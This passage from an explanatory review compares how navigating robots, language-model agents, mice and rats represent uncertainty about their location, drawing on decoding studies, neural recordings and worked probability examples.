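In Memory Maze the decoder gets the true pose, whereas the robot studied by Janny and colleagues gets estimates of its pose as part of its input. They trained its network in simulation, mainly by reward, and then ran 262 navigation episodes in a real building. Like the blind agents, the robot has to reach a point given relative to its start. It receives images from a colour camera and a ring of distances from four depth sensors. It also gets two estimates of its position relative to the start, one from its wheels and the other from a program that matches laser scans to a map.

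That program is a particle filter. If the scans fit two places, its particles can cover both, but the network receives only one position. The choice between possible locations can therefore happen in the filter, outside the network memory that Janny and colleagues examine. They also trained the network to predict the goal's current direction and distance from what its memory held, using the simulator's true values as targets, so the memory was bound to contain some information about position.

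Janny and colleagues first used a linear decoder to predict the robot's pose over the next 20 steps, or about six seconds, from its memory at one moment. On simulated walks in new buildings, the position error was 0.77 m. It fell to 0.44 m when the decoder also received the goal and the last action before each predicted pose. They take this as evidence that the memory contains a model of the robot's motion and a short-term plan. But the network also receives the robot's present velocity, which a decoder could use to extend the current path in a straight line. Predicting turns that this extension misses would be clearer evidence of a plan. As with the blind agents' future positions, a single predicted path can't show that the robot might go either way at a junction.

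Another decoder drew a map of the 3 by 3 m area around the robot. Its maps matched the real building well, even near doors and glass walls, but the errors were large in the zone that the depth sensors can't see. The decoder should have been able to fill in at least some of that zone if the memory had kept what the robot saw there earlier. The errors therefore suggest that much of the map came from the current readings, although the robot may never have seen some of that floor.

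Erasing the memory showed how much the robot depends on it. Janny and colleagues set it to zero at regular intervals and restarted the coordinates at the same moment, so that the robot would still know where the goal was:

| Memory erased | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Only within 2 m of the goal | 100% | 63.3% |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
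| Also every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |

With about 20 episodes per row, each failure lowers the success rate by about five points. A robot that loses its memory every three seconds still reaches most goals, whereas the blind agents almost never succeeded with only the latest observation. Janny and colleagues attribute the failures to the robot forgetting which parts of the building it has explored and getting stuck. A sighted robot seems to need its memory mainly for what it can't currently see.

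### Prediction and correction

Janny and colleagues also argue that the network predicts the robot's position and corrects it with sensor readings, somewhat like a Kalman filter. To test this in simulation, they disturbed either the robot's response to commands or its wheel-based position estimate. They compared the disturbances by "distance to belief", the average distance between the paths that the same commands produce before and after the disturbance. "Belief" here means the motion that the robot learned to expect in training, not a probability distribution over places.

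Disturbing the wheel-based estimate reduced success the most, but slower responses and weaker damping did almost as much harm. This shows that the robot relies on its sensors and on familiar motion. However, a robot that responds late to commands can overshoot a doorway even if it knows exactly where it is, so part of the harm may come from control rather than from a wrong prediction of position.

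A Kalman filter also adjusts how much it trusts each source. If P is the variance of the predicted position and R the variance of the reading, the correction moves the estimate by a fraction

K = P / (P + R)

of the distance towards the reading. Suppose both variances are 0.01 m². A reading that is 50 cm from the predicted position then moves the estimate by 25 cm. If the robot has driven for a while without readings and P has grown to 0.04 m², the same reading should move it by 40 cm. A network that always took the midpoint would move it by 25 cm in both cases, yet it would also suffer from disturbed sensors and unfamiliar motion. Decoding the robot's position after gaps of different lengths would distinguish the two, and would show whether the memory contains a measure of its own uncertainty.

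Vision contributes to the correction mostly through depth. When Janny and colleagues estimated how much each input adds to the robot's success, the wheel-based position and the depth readings added the most, and colour images and the particle filter's position added far less.

No test put the robot in look-alike places. The closest trial estimated position by matching camera images to a database of about 12,000 pictures of the building, instead of using laser scans. The success rate dropped to 42.9 per cent, which Janny and colleagues attribute to the robot failing to stop precisely at the goal. Image matching can also confuse similar corridors, so a researcher could use this set-up to test ambiguity. They could give the robot a false match in a corridor that looks like the true one, and check whether the decoded position moves to the false location, stays at the true one or splits between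 the two.

### Language models that can see the whole grid

Studies of language-model agents come closer to decoding a distribution over places, but so far only in tasks where the agent's position is not in doubt. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b a text maze with the agent's position marked. The maze has 39 walkable cells, a key, a locked door and a goal. The model receives the full grid at every step, reasons in words and then chooses one of four moves.

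A decoder assigned a probability to every cell from the model's internal activations. On situations outside the training data, its most probable cell was correct 34.8 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The share of predictions within one step of the true cell fell from 95.5 to 60.8 per cent. The entropy of the decoded belief, which also covers the key and the door, rose from 2.79 to 3.02.

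An ideal observer would have zero entropy here, because the prompt shows exactly where the agent is. The spread must therefore come from the loss decomposition's other two sources, which are information that the activations have lost and information that the decoder fails to extract. There is good reason to suspect the decoder, because the average entropy over all decisions before reasoning was only 1.49, and most of those decisions were in situations that the decoder had trained on. Nothing made the agent's position more uncertain in the other situations. The decline after reasoning could also have a harmless explanation, since a language model can attend to earlier text and needn't copy its position into the activations just before it answers.

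Okcu and colleagues add a way to measure whether an action fits a belief. They use the agent's moves to estimate the value it assigns to each state, then split the expected loss of a move into two parts. One is the loss compared with the best single move under the belief, which they call the belief-action gap. The other is what the agent would gain by learning its true state before moving. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that it is in corridor A and otherwise in B, and it earns a reward of 1 for turning left in A or right in B. Turning left yields 0.8 on average, and knowing the corridor would yield 1, so the agent would gain 0.2 by learning where it is. Turning right yields only 0.2 on average, so the belief-action gap for that move is 0.6.

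After reasoning, the gap fell from 0.32 to 0.20 in situations new to the decoder, while the value of certainty rose from 0.38 to 0.47. Moves became more consistent with the decoded belief even as that belief became less precise. Both figures are affected by any error in the decoder or in the estimated values, which predicted the model's moves correctly in only 29 per cent of cases before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards. The same calculation would be more informative for an agent in look-alike corridors, with a Bayes filter supplying the belief.

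The related study *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decodes maps from the same model and shares several authors with Okcu and colleagues' paper. It deliberately uses fully visible grids because language models, including frontier models of the time, did badly in partly hidden ones and often backtracked needlessly. In *MazeEval* (2025), the model sees only how far it can move in each direction, but the prompt also gives its coordinates and lists everything it saw earlier, so two junctions with identical surroundings would still have different coordinates.

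Better evidence that language models track uncertain states comes from outside navigation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gave ordinary language models long sequences from 40 processes with hidden states and decoded the ideal beliefs about those states from the models' activations. In processes where the activations should in theory hold more information about the belief than the next-symbol prediction does, the decoders found this surplus, and its size followed the theory. A random walk through a maze can be written as such a process, with places as the hidden states and moves and views as the symbols. The method could therefore work in look-alike corridors with little change, although for an agent that chooses its own moves, the ideal beliefs would have to be computed with a filter that accounts for those choices.

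### Maps that a model writes down

Researchers can also ask a language model where things are, but its stated beliefs may differ from what a decoder finds in its activations. Okcu and colleagues partly compared the two by questioning the model in separate runs. The uncertainty in its answers fell as it approached a decision, whereas the decoded entropy was higher after reasoning than before, though the two results come from different samples of decisions. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly stated that the way was blocked and chose the move anyway.

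Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, used stated maps to study models that have to explore. The model starts somewhere in three connected rooms containing twelve objects. It has only a 90-degree field of view, given as an image or a description such as "front-left and near". After each step, it writes down the coordinates of every object it has seen. These coordinates are relative to its starting pose, so its initial position is known even if its location in the building is not.

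| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final map correct | 80.0% | 81.4% | 32.2% | 52.1% |
| Own position | 86.7% | 85.2% | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Object positions stay as good | 67.6% | 67.7% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Unobserved areas recognised | 64.5% | 79.2% | 53.7% | 70.2% |

The models tracked their own position fairly well, especially from text. They were worse at keeping correct information about objects, and often replaced an object's correct position with a wrong one. A recurrent network may make this error because its memory has lost the old observation. A language model usually still has the earlier observations in its prompt, so it may instead be rebuilding the map each time and making new mistakes.

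The last row is the closest this test comes to measuring uncertainty. The model receives a set of points on a plan and has to pick out those in areas it hasn't observed. Finding these points raises the score, and wrong picks lower it. This shows whether the model can distinguish areas it has observed from those it hasn't, but not whether it would divide its confidence correctly between two places that fit the same observations.

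The models answered about 95 per cent of the spatial questions correctly when Zhang and colleagues gave them the true map, so the map format contains the information the questions require. This does not show that the models normally answer from the map they write down. *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026) trains a vision-language model to update a top-down map as it explores, which makes the written map part of the agent. It also turns the model's spatial statements into short code snippets, so that a program can check, for example, whether one object lies to the left of another. Such a map is easier to inspect than a decoded one, but a single set of coordinates can't represent two location hypotheses.

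Zhang and colleagues' text version already has most of what is needed to test such hypotheses. To measure how efficiently a model explores, a program counts the positions for each object that are still consistent with everything the model has observed. If an object could initially be in any of 108 cells and four remain, the uncertainty about its position has fallen from 6.75 to 2 bits, assuming all cells are equally likely. A researcher could ask the model for a probability for each cell instead of one pair of coordinates, decode a second distribution from its activations, and compare both with the program's list of possible cells.

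## Recordings from animals that are unsure where they are

Studies of artificial agents rarely test whether a memory represents two possible locations at once or switches between them, but neuroscientists have studied this in animals. One group recorded from mice that had narrowed their location down to two places, and concluded that the brain represents both locations at once. Another group analysed recordings from rats and found that the brain represents possible paths one after another.

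### Two identical dots in the dark

Voigts and colleagues trained mice in a dark, circular arena 50 cm across, with 16 identical ports in its wall. Two identical dots on the floor, a and b, were the only landmarks, and only the port at b gave water. A computer lit a dot only when the mouse came within about 10 cm of it, so the mouse never saw both at once. The angle between the dots stayed the same, but the computer rotated the whole layout at random between trials. To hide the rotation, it made the mouse chase six to eight blinking dots before each new trial.

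Suppose that two dots, a and b, look the same, and that b lies a quarter turn counterclockwise from a. A mouse that finds a dot could be at either one, and it can tell them apart only by the path between them. If it goes a quarter turn counterclockwise and meets the other dot, it is now at b, and if it meets the other dot after a quarter turn clockwise, it is now at a.

Voigts and colleagues analysed only sessions in which mice made more correct choices than errors, a level the mice took 30 to 40 days to reach. A mouse that knew dots marked special ports but couldn't tell them apart would choose the wrong port at least as often as the right one. The retrosplenial cortex combines visual signals with signals about position and self-motion. Other mice needed this region for a simpler task, in which they had to combine a hypothesis about location with what they saw, but not for a visual search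 without a memory component.

### The same dot after different paths

The recordings come from the retrosplenial cortex of four mice in 16 sessions, with roughly 50 to 90 neurons recorded at a time. The total of 984 neurons is a sum over sessions, so it may count some neurons more than once. In 486 trials, Voigts and colleagues decoded from the firing rates, better than chance, whether the mouse had seen no dots, one dot or both. Most neurons carried information about both the number of dots seen and the mouse's location. Their encoding of location also changed once the mouse had seen both dots.

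The activity differed from that during the chase between trials, so it was not a general count of dots. But knowing that a mouse has seen one dot is not enough to predict how it will interpret the next one. Voigts and colleagues therefore compared trials in which the second dot was dot a with trials in which it was dot b. From six sessions, they selected 133 trials in which the mice moved in much the same way just before and after the second dot appeared. Firing rates differed between the two groups of trials when the dot came into view and still differed 200 ms later. The same sight thus led to different activity depending on the mouse's earlier path.

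For one of these comparisons, they first passed the firing rates through an LSTM trained to decode location. The LSTM's memory could have preserved differences that had already disappeared from the neurons' activity, but this is unlikely because the raw firing rates also distinguished the two groups.

Firing in the five seconds before the second dot appeared also predicted whether the mouse's next port visit would be correct, but not in training sessions in which the mice performed poorly. When the activity before one dot was very similar to the activity that usually preceded the other, it tended to follow the other's usual course afterwards, which may explain some of the errors.

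### Two weighted places, or one dot and a path

MIT's 2025 news release *How the brain distinguishes between ambiguous hypotheses* calls this the first observation of brain activity that encodes simultaneous hypotheses. Mark Harnett, the study's senior author, says in the release that the region "holds these two hypotheses in mind at the same time".

The recordings are also consistent with a simpler memory, in which the neurons encode only that the mouse has seen one dot and is now a quarter turn counterclockwise from it. Given the layout, this is enough to work out both candidate locations, just as the count of sounds determines the belief in the tiger problem, and to identify the next dot. Before the second dot, the neurons tended to encode the mouse's position relative to the dot it had seen. Afterwards, they shifted towards encoding its position in the arena.

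Such a memory contains the information needed for two hypotheses, but it need not represent each place separately. The matched trials rule out a memory that records only "one dot seen", since such a memory would be the same before a and before b.

The experiment also can't show whether the activity represents the weight given to each possible location. After one dot, the two locations are equally likely, and they stay so until the mouse reaches a place where the other dot could be. If no dot appears there, that rules out one location. Voigts and colleagues found that the neural activity responded to such absences, but they left these cases out of their main comparisons because the mice had seen different things. Testing unequal weights would require changing the task. If a stayed dark in 60 per cent of trials, and mice were otherwise equally likely to find either dot first, the first dot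 would be b with probability 0.8. Researchers could then compare the neural activity with activity recorded when the two locations were equally likely.

### Artificial networks in the same situation

Voigts and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on a circular track with two to four identical landmarks. The main network has 128 recurrent units. It receives a noisy velocity signal and, at each landmark, a map of all the landmarks that does not show which one it has reached. Its output units resemble place cells. If unit j prefers location zⱼ and the agent is at x, the training target for that unit is

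φⱼ(x) = exp[(cos(zⱼ − x) − 1) / 2σ²], with σ = 30°

Because training penalises squared error, the network averages over the places the agent might be. It averages two patterns of activity rather than two coordinates, so its output can keep both peaks. If the agent is equally likely to be at 0° or 120°, the best output is 0.53 for the units that prefer those locations and 0.40 for the unit that prefers 60°. If the agent is definitely at 60°, the best output is 1 for that unit and 0.40 for the other two.

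The trained network showed two peaks after one landmark and one after two. Like the decoders of empty memories, it could produce two peaks merely because it lacked information. But it also located the agent as accurately as a particle filter, and more accurately than an estimator that keeps a single location and moves it to the nearest landmark at each encounter. The filter's uncertainty could be decoded from the network's hidden units. When the network received the identity of each landmark it reached, it did not develop the two-peaked states.

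The same input can have different effects because the network's activity before a and before b lies in different regions of the space of possible activity patterns. An identical landmark signal then moves the activity from each region to the pattern for the correct location.

The network only partly resembles the mice. In both, pairs of neurons that fired together after one landmark also tended to fire together after two. The correlation between these two sets of pairwise relationships was 0.74 in the mice and 0.73 in the network. But the relationships in the mice also persisted while they chased blinking dots, so they are a general property of the brain region rather than a sign of location hypotheses. In the network, a unit's activity at a given location often had two typical levels while the location was ambiguous, which Voigts and colleagues did not find in the mice. They conclude only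 that the brain activity is consistent with the network's mechanism.

### Possible paths in the rat hippocampus

Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, asked whether neurons represent a whole probability distribution at each moment or one possibility at a time. They reanalysed recordings from four rats searching for food in a 2 by 2 m arena. Each of the eight sessions included 68 to 242 neurons from the hippocampus, a brain area that contains place cells.

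While a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 10 times a second, a rhythm called theta. Within each theta cycle, the place cells trace a short path that starts slightly behind the rat and ends ahead of it. Early spikes best match the rat's location about 100 ms earlier, and late spikes match its location half a second later. The future is less certain than the past, so the uncertainty should grow within every cycle. Ujfalussy and Orbán could therefore compare lower and higher uncertainty thousands of times without changing the arena.

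They simulated rats whose neurons used one of four codes. The decoded locations became more scattered late in the cycle with all four, including a code that represents no uncertainty at all. More specific tests were therefore needed:

| Code | Activity at one moment | Prediction for late in the cycle | Result in the rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | the average expected location | differences between cycles grow more slowly than the decoding error | they grew faster |
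| Product | a distribution, with more spikes when it is narrower | total firing falls | it rose |
| Distributed distributional code (DDC) | a distribution, with each neuron's rate set by how much its place field overlaps it | the decoded distribution widens | its width hardly changed |
| Sampling | one location drawn at random from the distribution | differences between cycles grow faster than the decoding error | they grew faster |

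The test that separates the mean code from sampling depends on how much the decoded location changes between cycles. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rat's belief about a future location along one axis. If the neurons represent the mean of the belief, their estimate is typically off by about σ, but the mean itself changes little from one cycle to the next. If they represent random draws, the squared difference between two successive draws averages

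2σ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the draws. This ignores the rat's own movement and errors in decoding, which the simulations included. When ρ is close to 1, sampling looks like the mean code. When ρ is negative, successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides and the difference is larger than for independent draws.

In the rats, the differences were even larger than in the simulations with independent draws. In seven of the eight sessions, the decoded paths also alternated between the left and right of the rat's actual path more often than expected by chance. Both results suggest that the hippocampus represents different possible paths in successive theta cycles.

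The evidence against the DDC is weaker than the evidence against the product code. Total firing changed in the opposite direction from what the product code predicted. In the simulations, the DDC predicted only a slight widening, which could be hard to detect in real recordings. Ujfalussy and Orbán also point out that other brain areas may use either code.

Other recordings support the idea that the brain represents alternatives in turn. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, a review, describes how place cells in a rat at a fork trace one path and then the other. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that about half of the theta-modulated neurons in prefrontal cortex fired on every other theta cycle. According to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, firing for alternatives to an animal's actual location or direction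 occurs late in the theta cycle.

### How both findings could be right

The mice were unsure where they were, while the rats were mainly unsure where they would go next. An animal may need to keep track of two possible current locations for many seconds, but it can consider possible next moves briefly and repeatedly. The recordings also come from different brain regions, which may use different codes.

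The studies also measured activity on different timescales. To decode how many dots a mouse had seen, Voigts and colleagues smoothed the firing rates with a filter that averages over roughly the last three seconds. If the activity switched between two hypotheses on successive theta cycles, at eight cycles a second, the filter would shrink the alternation to about one eightieth. They also counted raw spikes over 750 ms, or about six theta cycles, which would average out most of the alternation too.

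Ujfalussy and Orbán note that sampling becomes equivalent to a DDC when activity is averaged over many cycles. If a neuron fires according to one randomly drawn location in each cycle, its average rate equals the overlap between its place field and the distribution. The recordings from the mice could therefore come from a region that represents both hypotheses continuously or one that alternates rapidly between them.

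Neurons in the mice fired more variably at a given location after the mice had found one dot than after they had found both. Sampling would produce this, but so would a steady code for both possible locations. The alternative location depends on whether the mouse found a or b first, so activity at the same true location would vary between trials even if it never switched between the two possibilities.

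A decoder trained on recordings made after the mouse has seen both dots, when it can know its location, might not detect switching after it has seen only one, because the neurons encoded location differently in the two phases. Recording from the hippocampus during the two-dot task would allow a more direct comparison, since Ujfalussy and Orbán predict that any increase in uncertainty should increase the variability between theta cycles.

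### Two estimates that move together

*Solving Navigational Uncertainty Using Grid Cells on Robots* (Milford, Wiles and Wyeth, 2010) describes a network that can represent two possible locations at once. Its units resemble grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations, although the original design dates from 2003, when there was little evidence of such cells. Each unit also responds to a particular heading, as some real grid cells do. The network controls a simulated robot in a square loop of corridors, where each place has the same visible cues as one other place.

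The robot first explores the corridors and learns which units are active when it sees each cue. Milford and colleagues then put the robot in a corner without telling it which one. When the robot sees a black cue, the network activates two clusters of units, one for each place where it has seen that view. As the robot moves, path integration shifts each cluster in the direction of the heading that cluster represents. The next cue strengthens the cluster for the correct place, and the other fades.

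Each unit must represent a complete pose, meaning both a place and a heading. Suppose the robot is either at corner C facing west or at corner D facing north. If some units represented only places and others only headings, the activity for C, D, west and north would also fit C facing north and D facing west, so the network could not determine which way to move each estimate.

To earn a reward, the robot had to turn at each cue towards the correct wall, which depended on its location. It succeeded in 53 per cent of 40 trials at the first cue and 93 per cent at the second. When the cues could not distinguish the possible locations at all, its success rate stayed between 48 and 63 per cent, which was not significantly different from chance.

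The sizes of the two clusters do not necessarily represent probabilities. Because units inhibit each other, the network tends towards a single cluster, and a stronger cluster can suppress a weaker one before the evidence justifies it. Milford and colleagues show that the network can maintain two hypotheses long enough to be useful, but not that it weights them as a Bayes filter would.

They also warn that an animal might solve their task with a rule about the sequence of cues, such as turning inwards after two cues of the same colour. The mice could also succeed with a similar rule, by searching counterclockwise after finding a dot and, if another dot appears, choosing its port. Success in either task therefore doesn't prove that an animal represents two places.

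### One time step of a decoder

Suppose one group of neurons represents place A and another represents place B. In one theta cycle, a group fires four spikes on average if only its own place is represented, and one if only the other place is. If the brain represents both places equally at once, as in a DDC, each group averages 2.5 spikes. If the brain instead samples one place per cycle, one group averages four spikes and the other averages one, and these averages switch between the groups from cycle to cycle.

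A decoder that assumes a single location multiplies the odds for A by four for every spike by which group A exceeds group B. If the spikes follow a Poisson distribution, its outputs in single cycles are:

| Decoder's output | Both places at once | One place per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 18% of cycles | 8% |
| 4 to 1 for either place | 33% | 16% |
| 16 to 1 or more for either place | 49% | 76% |

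Even when the neurons represent both places equally, random variation in the spikes makes the decoder strongly favour one of them in about half of the cycles, so its output seems to jump between A and B. An even split in one cycle can also occur when the neurons represent only one place.

The codes are easier to tell apart over many cycles. The difference in spike counts between the groups has a variance of 5 if the brain represents both places at once and 14 if it samples them equally often. A brain that had settled on one place would look like a sampling brain in any single cycle, but would keep favouring the same place across cycles.

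If the neurons instead encode "one dot seen, a quarter turn back", there may be no separate groups of neurons for places A and B that researchers could compare. A decoder trained on this activity while the location is ambiguous would still learn to give each place a probability of 0.5. Researchers can read an artificial network's memory exactly at every step, so they won't mistake random spikes for switching. They still have to determine whether the memory represents both places or only holds a record from which both could be inferred.
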